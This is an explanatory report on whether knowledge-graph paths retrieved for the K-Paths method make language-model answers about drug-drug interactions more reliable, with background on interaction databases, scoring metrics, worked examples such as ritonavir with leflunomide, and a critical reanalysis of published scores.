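# Knowledge-graph paths and the reliability of language-model answers about drug interactions

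## Drug interactions, knowledge graphs and what a reliable answer would be

A drug interaction occurs when one medicine changes the effect of another that the same person takes. Reference databases list hundreds of thousands of interactions, and pharmacists and prescribing software check prescriptions against those lists. Researchers now also ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, whether drugs interact. A model can answer from its training alone, or someone can first give it evidence: a short definition of each drug, passages of medical text, or chains of facts that connect the two drugs. This report examines whether such evidence makes the answers more reliable. This section covers the background in pharmacology, databases and how researchers score an answer.

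Drug interactions pose a moderate risk for any one prescription, but the total harm is large. *A scoping review on generative AI and large language models* (Ong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that interactions account for nearly 3% of hospital admissions and up to 5% of medication errors among inpatients.

### How drugs interact, and how badly

In a pharmacokinetic interaction, one drug alters another's concentration by changing how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down or excretes it. DDInter, an open database of interactions, gives the example of ketoconazole, an antifungal, and lovastatin, which lowers cholesterol. The enzyme CYP3A4 breaks down lovastatin. Ketoconazole blocks that enzyme, so lovastatin builds up in the blood and the risk of muscle damage rises.

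In a pharmacodynamic interaction, the drugs' effects add up or oppose each other, though their concentrations may not change. For example, benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) and opioids both act on the central nervous system, and together they can suppress breathing, sometimes to the point of coma or death. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ColdDDI*, a test suite for interaction prediction, that pharmacokinetic interactions often have an identifiable go-between such as an enzyme, whereas pharmacodynamic ones are more varied and run through receptors and longer biological pathways.

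Databases also grade interactions by severity. In DDInter, which holds 302,516 interaction records for 2,310 approved drugs, a major interaction is life-threatening or requires medical treatment to prevent serious harm. A moderate one may worsen the patient's illness or lead to a change of therapy. A minor one may increase side effects but usually does not require a change of therapy.

DrugBank, a larger database that began in 2006, uses the same three words with a different threshold. It counts an interaction as major if it should prompt a clinician to consider extra monitoring or a different treatment, a lower threshold than danger to life. DrugBank lists about 1.41 million interactions, nearly four times as many as in its previous version. Knox, Wilson and colleagues (2024) explain in *DrugBank 6.0* that part of the growth comes from letting curators enter an interaction between whole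 categories of drugs, which then applies to the members unless a more specific entry overrides it. Many DrugBank interactions are therefore inferred from drug categories and may never have been observed between the two drugs listed.

A check for drug interactions can miss a real interaction or raise a false alarm, and the consequences differ. If it misses the effect of ketoconazole on lovastatin, a patient may suffer muscle damage that a lower dose or another drug would have prevented. A false alarm takes up only a few moments of attention, but prescribers see alerts all day. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* (Shareef, Sridhar et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which clinicians ignored 90–95% of interaction alerts.

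Even the alerts that people heed have little proven benefit. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) reviewed eight studies with 43,413 patients. Alerts modestly changed what doctors prescribed but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent (odds ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.56 to 1.34). That interval is consistent with a real benefit and with none. A model that flagged every pair of drugs would probably be useless, even though it would miss no interactions.

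### Links, paths and retrieval

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between named things. "Ketoconazole inhibits CYP3A4" is one link, and "CYP3A4 breaks down lovastatin" is another. Because both links include CYP3A4, they form a path from ketoconazole to lovastatin. Each link is called a hop, so this path has two. The enzyme in the middle is the mediator, the item in the graph through which one drug could affect the other.

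Paths are useful because they can exist between drugs with no recorded interaction. If laboratory work shows that a new drug blocks CYP3A4, the graph then contains a path from that drug to lovastatin. But a path only suggests an interaction, because two drugs that use the same enzyme also have a two-hop path between them and may not interact. Liang and colleagues therefore count a shared enzyme as a mediator only if the roles of the two drugs are compatible with the interaction, for example if one blocks the enzyme and the other depends on it.

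Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means looking up outside material and adding it to a model's prompt before the model answers. If a user asks whether ketoconazole and lovastatin interact, a program searches the graph for both names, finds the path through CYP3A4, and adds it to the prompt as an English sentence. The model's weights do not change. The program could instead retrieve a definition of each drug or a paragraph from a prescribing label, and much of the experimental work compares these options.

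A common source of such links is Hetionet, a biomedical knowledge graph that connects drugs and diseases with genes, proteins and biological pathways. *K-Paths* (Abdullahi, Murtaza and colleagues, 2025) retrieves several short and varied paths for each question. It uses Hetionet together with known interactions because Hetionet alone is incomplete.

### Scoring an answer

Suppose a test has 100 pairs of interacting drugs, and the answer key grades 80 of the interactions moderate, 15 major and 5 minor. Method A answers "moderate" every time. Its accuracy, the share of its answers that match the key, is 80%, but it misses all 15 major interactions.

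Method B tries to tell the grades apart, with these results:

| Grade in the key | Pairs | B answers minor | B answers moderate | B answers major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Moderate | 80 | 8 | 60 | 12 |
| Major | 15 | 0 | 3 | 12 |

B gets 76 right, so on accuracy it loses to A. Macro F1 reverses the order. To compute it, one takes each grade separately and asks for two numbers. Precision is the share of the pairs given that grade that deserve it. Recall is the share of the pairs deserving that grade that receive it. (In a plain yes-or-no test, recall is the share of true interactions that a method finds.) The F1 for the grade combines them:

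F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each grade. Method A has precision 0.80 and recall 1 on moderate pairs, which gives an F1 of 0.89. It never uses the other two grades, so its F1 on each is zero by convention, and its macro F1 is 0.30. Method B has F1 scores of 0.47 on minor, 0.83 on moderate and 0.62 on major pairs, for a macro F1 of 0.64.

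Macro F1 gives the 5 minor pairs as much weight as the 80 moderate ones, so a few answers on a rare grade can change the score a good deal. If B called one more minor pair moderate, its score would fall by about 0.03, whereas one more error on a moderate pair would lower it by about 0.01.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

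Chance agreement depends on how often each side uses each grade. A always answers "moderate" and 80% of the key is "moderate", so chance agreement is 0.80. A's actual agreement is also 0.80, so its kappa is 0. For B, chance agreement is about 0.55 and kappa is 0.46. Perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1.

Many tests cover only whether two drugs interact at all, and the method assigns a confidence to each pair. The usual score is the AUC, the chance that a random true interaction gets a higher confidence than a random pair with no recorded interaction. Guessing gives 0.5, and so does giving every pair the same confidence. The AUC measures only ranking and does not depend on the confidence threshold for answering "yes", so a method can rank pairs very well and still answer "yes" to nearly all of them.

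### Who wrote the answer key

All of these scores depend on the answer key being correct, which is doubtful for severity in particular. In *Potential drug-drug interaction risks of selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors in outpatients*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) checked 3,476 prescriptions that included an SSRI antidepressant, all from a Beijing hospital, against two commercial interaction databases, Micromedex and Lexi-Interact. They compared severity grades for 32 drug pairs that appeared in both databases, and the grades matched for 5 of them (kappa = 0.034). The other 27 pairs were all graded major in Micromedex and moderate or minor in Lexi-Interact.

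Some of this gap probably comes from the comparison itself. *Potential drug-drug interactions in hospitalized patients with acute coronary syndrome* explains that Lexi-Interact has a severity scale but also uses letters for what a clinician should do, from A (no known interaction) through C (monitor therapy) to X (avoid the combination). Xu and colleagues matched those letters to Micromedex's severity grades, with C standing for moderate, even though the severity of an interaction is only related to what a clinician should do about it. The very low kappa is also less informative than it looks. Of the interactions that Micromedex identified in these prescriptions, 98.83% were major, so Micromedex was close to being Method A, and kappa against a nearly constant rater will be near zero almost regardless of the other rater's grades. The count of 5 in 32 is more informative than kappa here.

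Other comparisons give a milder picture, though not a comfortable one. *Categorical Analysis of Database Consistency in Reporting Drug-Drug Interactions for Cardiovascular Diseases* covered some 35,000 drug pairs in two interaction checkers and found kappas of 0.34 and 0.36 on severity, which is usually called fair agreement. Shareef and colleagues took 130 prescriptions that included an anticoagulant and looked them up in Micromedex, Lexicomp (the product family that includes Lexi-Interact) and Drugs.com. At least one of the three listed an interaction for 1,143 pairs. Only 107 pairs, about 9%, appeared in all three, and for just 39 of those did the three grades coincide. Amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug, with clopidogrel, which prevents clots, is a striking case:

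| Database | Severity | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Micromedex | Major | Avoid |
| Drugs.com | Moderate | Monitor |
| Lexicomp | Minor | No action |

Micromedex again listed the fewest pairs and rated the most as major, which suggests that its editors were more selective about which pairs to include, and not only harsher in rating severity.

More careful editing may not remove the disagreement. Ng Gibson, Koh and Talic surveyed clinicians, researchers and others for a 2026 consensus study on interaction checkers. Participants commented that severity categories overlap and that the line between mild and moderate is especially unclear. In the first round, 87.5% agreed that the clinical significance of an interaction often depends on context, such as the patient's other illnesses. A database that gives each pair of drugs a single grade can't reflect that context.

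A severity score measured against one database therefore measures agreement with that database's editors. A model that reproduced Micromedex perfectly would get 5 out of 32 on the Beijing pairs if scored against Lexi-Interact. Ong and colleagues describe a study in which Google's Bard chatbot reached a kappa of 0.02 with Lexicomp on severity. The kappa between Micromedex and Lexi-Interact was only 0.034, though the drugs were different and the comparison is rough. A low score of this kind does not by itself establish that the model, rather than the database, is wrong.

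Comparisons between two methods on the same answer key are more reliable than absolute scores because the key's quirks affect both, but they can still mislead. Six of the nine test collections that Liang and colleagues list, including their own, draw on DrugBank. If the evidence in the prompt also comes from DrugBank, a better score may partly reflect DrugBank's conventions.

The answer key is even less reliable for pairs marked "no interaction." *Unveiling Drug-Drug Interactions in Dental Patients* notes that when DrugBank's checker finds nothing for a pair, it displays a caution that this does not establish the absence of an interaction. Tests need negative examples, though, and researchers generally get them by sampling pairs with no recorded interaction. Liang and colleagues do this and describe such pairs as unlabeled, not as verified non-interactions. Some of what a test counts as false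 alarms may therefore be real interactions missing from the database.

The sampling also affects how the results carry over to practice. Liang and colleagues use one drug pair with no recorded interaction for every pair with one, so the answer to half the test questions is "yes". But the 565,731 interacting pairs in their data are only about 31% of all possible pairs among the 1,900 drugs (assuming each pair appears once). If someone ran a method over every pair, a larger share of the interactions it reported would therefore be false alarms.

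### Why tests hold out whole drugs

A test must hide some answers from the method, and the natural way is to remove some drug pairs from the training data. Suppose the data include 200 known interactions of ketoconazole, and the test removes only the pair with lovastatin. A method can answer "yes" for that pair because ketoconazole interacts with almost everything, without using any information about CYP3A4. It will score well on the test but have no basis for predictions about a new drug with no known interactions.

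The remedy is to test on unseen drugs, meaning drugs with no recorded interactions in the data that a method trained on or may look up. Liang and colleagues split their 1,900 drugs into a seen and an unseen group and train every method only on pairs from the seen group. They then test each method in three settings of increasing difficulty: both drugs seen, one drug unseen, and both unseen. The training data are the same in all three settings, so any drop in score between them comes from the test pairs. The second setting resembles the common situation in which a doctor adds a newly approved drug to an established prescription.

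This protection is incomplete for language models, because a drug left out of a test's training examples can still appear in thousands of web pages that the model was pretrained on.

### Accuracy, consistency and warranted trust

"Reliable" can mean several things, and an experiment that establishes one may not establish the others. The familiar meaning is accuracy. An answer is accurate if it matches the truth or, in practice, the best available answer key, with the reservations above.

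Consistency means that the model gives the same answer when someone repeats the question, rewords it or swaps the order of the drugs. A method that always answered "minor" in the example above would be perfectly consistent but right on only 5 pairs out of 100. A model can also be fairly accurate without being consistent, if its answers vary on a fair number of pairs but are right often enough. A pharmacist who asks only once cannot tell which pairs those are. Swapping the drugs needs a little care because interactions can have a direction, and DrugBank records a "subject" drug and an "affected" drug for each one. Ketoconazole raises the level of lovastatin, and a model should report this, with the same verdict and severity, whichever name comes first in the question.

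A user's trust in an answer is warranted when there are good grounds to rely on it. Whether a path printed beside the answer provides those grounds depends on what the model did with the path. Liang and colleagues distinguish having evidence from using it by masking the shared enzyme or target and checking whether the prediction changes. Suppose a model answers "yes" for ketoconazole and lovastatin and cites CYP3A4, but answers "yes" just as firmly when CYP3A4 is removed from its prompt. Both the answer and the explanation are correct, but a pharmacist who verified the CYP3A4 link would have learned little about whether to believe the model on the next pair, where the link might be wrong and the answer might be the same.

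## How K-Paths finds paths and turns them into sentences

K-Paths selects a few facts from a very large knowledge graph for a language model to read before it answers. A program adds known interactions to the graph, searches for short paths between the two items in the question, discards paths of a kind it already has, and writes out the rest in English. None of this requires training. Abdullahi and colleagues use it for three kinds of question: how severe an interaction is (with DDInter as the answer key), which of 86 types of interaction occurs (DrugBank), and whether a drug treats a disease, only eases its symptoms or has no established use for it (PharmacotherapyDB, a catalogue of drug therapies).

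### Building the graph

The version of Hetionet that Abdullahi and colleagues use combines 29 databases. Its 33,765 nodes are things such as drugs, genes, diseases and side effects, and 1,690,693 links of 23 types connect them. For example, a link can show that a drug binds a gene, causes a side effect, treats a disease or resembles another drug. Hetionet does not separate a gene from the protein it encodes, so an enzyme such as CYP3A4 appears as a gene.

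None of these link types records that two drugs interact, so Abdullahi and colleagues add the interactions from the training set. For DDInter, this adds three link types (minor, moderate and major) and about 73,000 links.

The added links can help even with an unseen drug. Suppose a new drug has no recorded interactions, but Hetionet lists it as resembling an older drug that has a major interaction with warfarin. The graph then contains a two-hop path from the new drug to warfarin, and a model can reason by analogy. The K-Paths team's dataset page, Tassy24's *DrugBank Inductive Reasoning*, gives an example path for glycopyrronium and cyclopentolate, which both block the nerve signal acetylcholine. The path starts by linking glycopyrronium to homatropine, a drug it resembles.

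Before it searches, K-Paths removes any direct link between the two items in the question. Otherwise, the shortest path between ritonavir and leflunomide could be the link that grades their interaction, which contains the answer.

The published link counts leave some doubt about which interactions the graph contained at test time. The test-time graph for DrugBank has exactly 31,984 more links than Hetionet, and the one for PharmacotherapyDB has exactly 252 more. These are the numbers of test questions in the two collections, although one would expect the added links to be the training interactions. This may be harmless if Abdullahi and colleagues counted the queried pairs as links but hid them during the search. But if the search could use the answers to other test questions, the supposedly unseen drugs had recorded interactions in the graph, and the paths were better evidence than anyone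 would have for a truly new drug.

### Searching for short paths

K-Paths looks for the K shortest paths between the two items, with K set to 10 and a maximum length of three hops. Abdullahi and colleagues chose the three-hop limit because longer paths tend to add noise and are harder to interpret.

The hop limit also excludes some biological connections between drugs. Two drugs that act on different genes in the same biological process are four hops apart: drug to gene, gene to process, process to gene, gene to drug. Hetionet has four types of link between genes and the processes, pathways and other groupings they belong to, and none appears in the paths K-Paths retrieved for any of the three collections. This probably matters most for pharmacodynamic interactions, which often run through longer pathways.

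The search uses an algorithm that Jin Yen published in 1971. It first finds the shortest path by any standard method. Then, at each node along that path before the destination, it keeps the part already travelled, blocks the link that the path takes next, and finds the shortest detour to the destination. Each resulting path goes on a list of candidates, and the shortest candidate becomes the second path. The algorithm repeats these steps on each newly accepted path until it has enough paths or runs out of candidates. In these later rounds, it blocks the next link of every accepted path that begins with the same stretch. A detour may not return to a node in the part already travelled, so no path contains a loop.

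A toy graph with three drugs (A, B and C) and two enzymes shows the steps. The question is about A and B, and the graph has seven links:

- A and B both bind enzyme 1.
- A and B both bind enzyme 2.
- A resembles C.
- C binds enzyme 1.
- C has a major interaction with B, which comes from the training set.

The three shortest paths have two hops each. Suppose the algorithm takes A – enzyme 1 – B first. It then looks for detours. It first blocks the link from A to enzyme 1 and finds A – enzyme 2 – B. Next, it keeps the hop from A to enzyme 1, blocks the link from enzyme 1 to B, and finds A – enzyme 1 – C – B, which has three hops. It takes the shorter detour, A – enzyme 2 – B, as the second path.

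To find the third path, the algorithm looks for a detour from enzyme 2 and finds none, then blocks A's links to both enzymes and finds A – C – B. It accepts this path because it is shorter than the three-hop candidate left over from the previous round. A detour at C then gives A – C – enzyme 1 – B. The algorithm accepts the two three-hop paths as the fourth and fifth, and no more remain.

### Keeping one path of each kind

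The shortest paths between two drugs are often nearly identical. Two drugs might share dozens of side effects, and ten sentences about shared side effects would fill the prompt. K-Paths therefore keeps a path only if no path it has already kept has the same sequence of relation types. For a path through nodes v₀, v₁, …, vₙ connected by relations r₁, …, rₙ, that sequence is (r₁, …, rₙ), regardless of which nodes lie in between.

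In the toy graph, the filter removes one path of the five:

| Order found | Path | Relation types | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A – enzyme 1 – B | binds, is bound by | Keep |
| 2 | A – enzyme 2 – B | binds, is bound by | Drop |
| 3 | A – C – B | resembles, major interaction | Keep |
| 4 | A – enzyme 1 – C – B | binds, is bound by, major interaction | Keep |
| 5 | A – C – enzyme 1 – B | resembles, binds, is bound by | Keep |

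Abdullahi and colleagues found that scores fell when they removed the filter, so variety seems to help on average. But the filter can drop important facts in particular cases. In the toy example, it drops enzyme 2 only because the algorithm reached enzyme 1 first, and the two paths are equally long. Suppose enzyme 2 clears most of drug B from the body and drug A blocks it, while enzyme 1 clears only a trace of B. The filter would then drop the fact a pharmacist most needs. The filtered paths also don't show the model whether the drugs share one enzyme or five. These problems follow from the published rule, but the rule doesn't show how often they change an answer.

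Another way to choose among paths is to weight them by type. *Systematic integration of biomedical knowledge prioritizes drugs for repurposing*, the paper that introduced Hetionet, describes an algorithm that learns which types of drug–disease path distinguish treatments from non-treatments. K-Paths does not use such weights, so it needs no training, but it gives a path through a shared side effect the same standing in the prompt as one through a shared enzyme. Weighting paths by type would not fully solve the problem in the toy graph, since the paths through enzymes 1 and 2 are of the same type.

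### The prompt

The program writes each remaining path as a sentence and labels the items with their types, for example "Ritonavir binds CYP2C9 (Gene) and CYP2C9 (Gene) is bound by Leflunomide". Up to ten of these sentences go into a fixed prompt, which instructs the model to act as an expert in pharmacodynamics, combine the graph information with its own medical knowledge, and rely on known mechanisms, drug effects or similarities to related compounds. For comparison, Abdullahi and colleagues also run the prompt with no evidence, and with definitions instead of paths.

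For DDInter, the model must answer "major", "moderate" or "minor", with no option for drugs that do not interact. The test therefore covers only the severity of a known interaction, which is easier to judge than what a pharmacist faces with an unfamiliar pair. For PharmacotherapyDB, the choices are "disease modifying", "palliates" (eases symptoms) and "non-indication".

For DrugBank, the model describes the interaction in its own words, because listing all 86 types in some 30,000 prompts would have been expensive and the model did better without the list in early trials. A program then uses the reply's wording to match it to one of the dataset's categories. If nothing matches, the program assigns the most common category in the training set. Abdullahi and colleagues apply this rule to all three collections, so an unmatched reply still scores as correct whenever the most common category is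 the right one.

### When a drug is missing from the graph

K-Paths can find a path only if both items have links in the graph. All 252 PharmacotherapyDB questions meet this condition, but many questions about drug pairs do not:

| Test questions | DDInter | DrugBank |
|---|---|---|
| Graph connects both drugs | 13,841 | 27,983 |
| Graph has information on only one drug | 5,494 | 3,987 |
| Graph has information on neither drug | 104 | 14 |

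In about 29% of the DDInter questions, the model gets no path between the two drugs. If the graph has information on one drug, the prompt includes what the program found about that drug. If it has nothing on either, the prompt contains no graph evidence and the model answers from its training alone.

Abdullahi and colleagues give an example in which K-Paths found facts about only one of the two drugs. The question is about mipomersen, which lowers cholesterol, and oxymetholone, an anabolic steroid. DDInter grades their interaction as major. K-Paths retrieved only that mipomersen has major interactions with regorafenib and with diclofenac. The model answered "minor" with no evidence, "major" when given definitions and "moderate" when given the K-Paths facts.

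Abdullahi and colleagues suggest that the model made too little use of helpful cues, but it is not obvious that it should have used them more. Mipomersen's interactions with two other drugs suggest that it is risky in general but provide no specific information about oxymetholone. A model that answered "major" for that reason would be using the shortcut that tests on unseen drugs are meant to prevent.

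### Ritonavir with leflunomide

The paper's main example is the interaction between ritonavir, an HIV drug, and leflunomide, a rheumatoid arthritis drug. DDInter lists the interaction as major.

| Evidence in the prompt | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| None | Moderate |
| Definitions: ritonavir is an HIV protease inhibitor that makes other protease inhibitors more effective, and it raises drug levels by inhibiting CYP3A. Leflunomide is an antirheumatic drug that inhibits pyrimidine synthesis. | Moderate |
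| Paths: both drugs bind CYP2C9, and both cause neutropenia. | Major |

The model switched to the correct answer when it read the paths, but the CYP2C9 path gives that answer little support. As with ketoconazole and lovastatin, each drug's role matters, and the word "binds" does not specify that role. An inhibitor slows the enzyme, an inducer leads the body to make more of it, and a substrate is a drug that the enzyme breaks down.

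The missing roles could reverse the conclusion, because the sentence in the prompt would be the same whether a drug inhibits or induces CYP2C9. DrugBank lists leflunomide as both a substrate and an inhibitor of CYP2C9, so either drug might affect the other. It also cites a case report of a woman who developed acute hepatitis, apparently from leflunomide, and had inherited the slowest-working form of CYP2C9. The report suggests that the two may be related, though one case is thin evidence. If they are, a drug that inhibits CYP2C9 would make leflunomide more dangerous, and one that induces the enzyme might make it safer. Evigrade's *ritonavir × Warfarin*, a page from a small interaction checker, describes ritonavir as a long-term inducer of CYP2C9, although it inhibits CYP3A4. On that account, the enzyme path would, if anything, point away from a "major" interaction.

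A database can record each drug's role in an interaction. MecDDI's *Drug General Information* page for ritonavir and rifapentine, a tuberculosis drug, lists ritonavir as a CYP3A4 substrate and rifapentine as a CYP3A4 inducer. A reader can infer that rifapentine speeds up the removal of ritonavir. A sentence stating only that both drugs bind CYP3A4 would not show which drug is affected or whether its level rises or falls.

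The neutropenia path is better evidence. Neutropenia is a potentially life-threatening shortage of the white blood cells that fight infection. Two drugs that each cause it may well be worse together, and Abdullahi and colleagues single out this path in explaining the model's answer. But the path does not include how often either drug causes neutropenia, so the sentence would be the same whether it occurred in one patient in ten or one in ten thousand. The path also doesn't show that the two risks add up.

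DDInter's grade may also have a different basis. Its entry *Interaction between Leflunomide and Rosuvastatin* also grades leflunomide with a cholesterol drug as major. The first reason given is that other drugs that harm the liver can increase the risk of liver injury from leflunomide. The European Medicines Agency warns of rare but severe, sometimes fatal, liver injury with leflunomide, and notes that patients were frequently taking other medicines toxic to the liver. Ritonavir can also harm the liver. NCBI, a US government centre that publishes biomedical references, reproduces a case in which a patient on another HIV drug developed a fatty liver and a dangerous build-up of lactic acid after doctors added ritonavir.

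If liver injury is the main reason for DDInter's grade, the model reached the right answer through evidence about white blood cells. The filter may have contributed to this, because it keeps only one path for each sequence of relation types. A path through a liver side effect that both drugs cause would have the sequence "causes, is caused by", the same as the neutropenia path. If Hetionet records such a side effect for both drugs, the filter had to discard one of the two paths, and it had no way to select the more relevant one.

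### Dose, timing and breakdown products

The links in Hetionet also don't include dose, which matters for ritonavir because doctors use it in two ways. According to DrugBank, modern HIV treatment uses a low dose to block CYP3A4, so that the body removes the other protease inhibitors more slowly. When ritonavir is itself the treatment, the dose is much higher, with a maximum of 600 mg twice a day according to PrescriberPoint's *Ritonavir Prescribing Information*. Hetionet has only one node for ritonavir, so every path through it is the same for both uses.

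A path leaves out advice that a prescriber could act on. For example, DDInter's record for leflunomide and rosuvastatin grades the interaction as major but does not rule out taking the drugs together. For patients who need both, it gives a limit of 10 mg of rosuvastatin a day and a schedule of liver tests. A path between the two drugs would show at most a shared protein or side effect.

The DDInter record also covers drugs that a patient starts after stopping leflunomide, as well as those taken alongside it, because leflunomide's active product can take up to two years to leave the body without a special washout treatment. In K-Paths, the question is what happens when two drugs are "used together", and the graph contains nothing to show that one of them can still act long after the last tablet.

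That active product is a separate substance, teriflunomide. The liver converts most leflunomide into it, and it produces the drug's effect, according to Unbound Medicine's *leflunomide* entry. DDInter reports that teriflunomide blocks several transporters that help clear rosuvastatin from the blood. A graph might link those transporters only to teriflunomide. The path from leflunomide would then need an extra link, "the liver converts leflunomide into teriflunomide", but Hetionet has no link type for one drug turning into another.

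### Vincristine for muscle cancer

In the paper's second example, the question is what effect vincristine, a chemotherapy drug, has on muscle cancer. The correct answer in PharmacotherapyDB is "disease modifying".

| Evidence in the prompt | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| None | Non-indication |
| Definitions: vincristine is an antitumour drug that treats leukaemia, lymphoma, Hodgkin's disease and other blood disorders. Muscle cancer is a cancer of the musculoskeletal system located in the muscle. | Non-indication |
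| Paths: vincristine treats kidney cancer, which resembles muscle cancer. Vincristine downregulates TP53, a gene associated with muscle cancer. | Disease modifying |

Abdullahi and colleagues conclude that the model failed to infer from the definition that vincristine could be used for muscle cancer, and that definitions lack the relations a model needs. The definition is arguably misleading too, because the only diseases it names are disorders of the blood or the lymphatic system. A careful reader relying on it alone might well decide that vincristine does not treat solid tumours in muscle. The first path corrects that impression, because kidney cancer is a solid tumour.

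The first path, though, is only an argument by analogy. It does not specify how kidney cancer resembles muscle cancer, and drugs that work on one solid tumour often fail on another. The same reasoning would count every drug that treats kidney cancer as a treatment for muscle cancer and for any other disease that Hetionet lists as resembling kidney cancer. Such an analogy may be a reasonable way to pick candidates for laboratory study, but it is a poor basis for treating a patient.

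The second path looks more like a mechanism, but it may suggest the wrong effect. "Downregulates" means that vincristine lowers the activity of TP53. TP53 is a tumour suppressor, a gene whose protein normally stops damaged cells from multiplying, so lower activity alone would be a reason to expect more tumour growth. The path links TP53 to muscle cancer only by "associated with", which does not indicate whether more or less TP53 activity would help. Vincristine works mainly by stopping cells from dividing, which neither path includes.

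The analogy with kidney cancer therefore supports "disease modifying" better than the TP53 path, which gives almost no support. The model received both paths at once, so we can't tell from its changed answer which one it relied on.

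## What K-Paths measured with no context, with definitions and with paths

Abdullahi and colleagues chose the ritonavir and vincristine examples to illustrate their method. The examples show that paths can change an answer, but not how often they improve one. The main experiment used 19,439 test questions from DDInter, 31,984 from DrugBank and 252 from PharmacotherapyDB. Models with no training on the task did best with paths on all three collections. A model trained on labelled examples did about as well with definitions as with paths, and slightly better with definitions on two of the collections.

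The first result is hard to interpret because the paths include both biological facts and recorded interactions of other drugs, and the latter are the same kind of fact the test asks for.

### The set-up

Each drug-pair question in the test includes at least one drug that is absent from the training set, and some include two. The drug definitions come from DrugBank, and the disease definitions come from the Disease Ontology, a standard catalogue of disease terms.

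Abdullahi and colleagues tested six models, including two sizes of Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model from Meta, and Tx-Gemma, a Google model specialised for drug development. The two Llama models have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

The Llama models always output the most likely next word, so the same prompt should give the same answer each time. The experiment therefore measures accuracy, not whether an answer would stay the same if the prompt were reworded.

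### Scores without training

This table gives macro F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, with accuracy in brackets.

| Test | Model | No context | Definitions | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDInter (severity) | Llama 8B | 33.3 (69.1%) | 33.5 (70.4%) | 46.8 (75.9%) |
| DDInter (severity) | Llama 70B | 40.0 (70.5%) | 37.1 (71.6%) | 46.2 (78.0%) |
| PharmacotherapyDB (drug and disease) | Llama 8B | 51.9 (57.9%) | 51.7 (57.5%) | 64.4 (69.4%) |
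| PharmacotherapyDB (drug and disease) | Llama 70B | 59.0 (60.7%) | 61.1 (62.3%) | 67.5 (71.0%) |
| DrugBank (interaction type) | Llama 8B | 0.7 (31.4%) | 0.7 (31.6%) | 40.5 (55.5%) |
| DrugBank (interaction type) | Llama 70B | 1.4 (31.3%) | 1.0 (30.5%) | 46.9 (57.7%) |

Paths helped both Llama models on every test. Definitions made little difference, and they lowered the 70B model's F1 on DDInter by about 3 points.

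The paper makes two slips in summarizing these gains. The abstract swaps the 70B model's gains on severity and on drug–disease questions, and the text presents gains over no context as gains over definitions. With paths, the 70B model scored 6.2 points higher on severity than with no context and 9.1 points higher than with definitions.

Paths helped some models more than others. The larger Tx-Gemma, with 27 billion parameters, gained 19.8 points on severity but only 4.0 on the drug–disease questions.

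Abdullahi and colleagues explain both the pattern and the vincristine example by saying that definitions lack the relations that paths supply. This is plausible, but it is not the only explanation that fits the scores.

### On severity, most of the gain is in the rarer grades

Accuracy on DDInter looks respectable even with no context, but a program that ignored the question could match it. The published accuracy and kappa are enough to show this. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives

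chance agreement = (accuracy − kappa) / (1 − kappa)

With definitions, the 8B model has an accuracy of 0.704 and a kappa of 0.055, which implies a chance agreement of 0.687. Chance agreement is an average of the three grades' shares of the answer key, weighted by how often the model uses each grade, so it cannot exceed the share of the most common grade. That grade, almost certainly "moderate", must therefore make up at least 68.7% of the key.

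A program that always answered "moderate" would then have an accuracy of at least 68.7% and a macro F1 of about 27. With no context, the 8B model had an accuracy of 69.1% and a kappa of 0.04. This is close to Method A from the earlier example, which always answers "moderate".

With paths, the model's kappa rose to 0.37 and chance agreement fell to 0.62, which suggests that it used the major and minor grades more often. Its accuracy suggests an F1 of about 84 on moderate pairs, which would put its average F1 on major and minor pairs at roughly 28. The same calculation with no context gives about 9. This is an improvement, but a pharmacist still couldn't rely on a model at this level to identify major interactions.

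The same arithmetic helps to explain how definitions could raise the 70B model's accuracy by a point while lowering its F1. Its chance agreement rose from 0.64 to 0.67, most likely because it answered "moderate" more often, which helps accuracy when most of the correct answers are "moderate". But its kappa fell from 0.19 to 0.13, which means it became worse at telling the grades apart.

The size of the gain on DDInter also depends heavily on which no-context score one starts from. Abdullahi and colleagues report three for the same 8B model, one of them in a conference abstract on K-Paths, *LLM-Powered Graph Reasoning for Knowledge Discovery*:

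| Where the score appears | No context | Paths | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main results | 33.3 | 46.8 | 13.4 |
| Tests on validation data | 12.7 | 46.7 | 34.1 |
| Conference abstract | 14.7 | 47.0 | 32.3 |

The scores with paths barely differ, but the two lower no-context scores are about half what a model would get by always answering "moderate", assuming a similar mix of grades. In those runs the model must have given a rarer grade too often, perhaps "major". A change to the prompt or to the program that reads the replies could have caused this.

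Some of the larger gains probably came from correcting the model's estimate of how common each grade is. Adding the sentence "most interactions in this database are moderate" to the prompt might have produced much of the same correction, and would have been a useful comparison. The 13-point gain is safer to quote.

### The drug–disease questions are a cleaner but smaller test

PharmacotherapyDB avoids several of these problems. The prompt lists the three possible answers, the graph has information on both items in every question, and the most common answer makes up a smaller share of the answer key.

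The test has only 252 questions, so accuracy has a margin of error of nearly 6 points in either direction. The 8B model answered 146 correctly with no context and 175 with paths. Both totals come from the same questions, so the comparison depends only on those the model got right in one condition and wrong in the other. Even if the two sets of correct answers overlapped as little as the totals allow, a net gain of 29 would be unlikely to arise by chance (p below 0.05, treating the questions as independent). The apparent benefit of definitions for the 70B model is only four questions (157 against 153) and could easily be noise.

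These results are probably the paper's best evidence that paths help a model that has not been trained on the task. But they do not show that the model reasons about mechanisms. Given a path such as "vincristine treats kidney cancer, which resembles muscle cancer", a model could do well by assuming that vincristine also treats muscle cancer.

### Model size

With paths, the 8B model scored slightly higher on severity than the 70B model (46.8 against 46.2), although it had started nearly 7 points behind. Abdullahi and colleagues suggest that good external evidence may reduce the need for a larger model. If so, this would matter to a hospital that wants to run a small model on its own computers.

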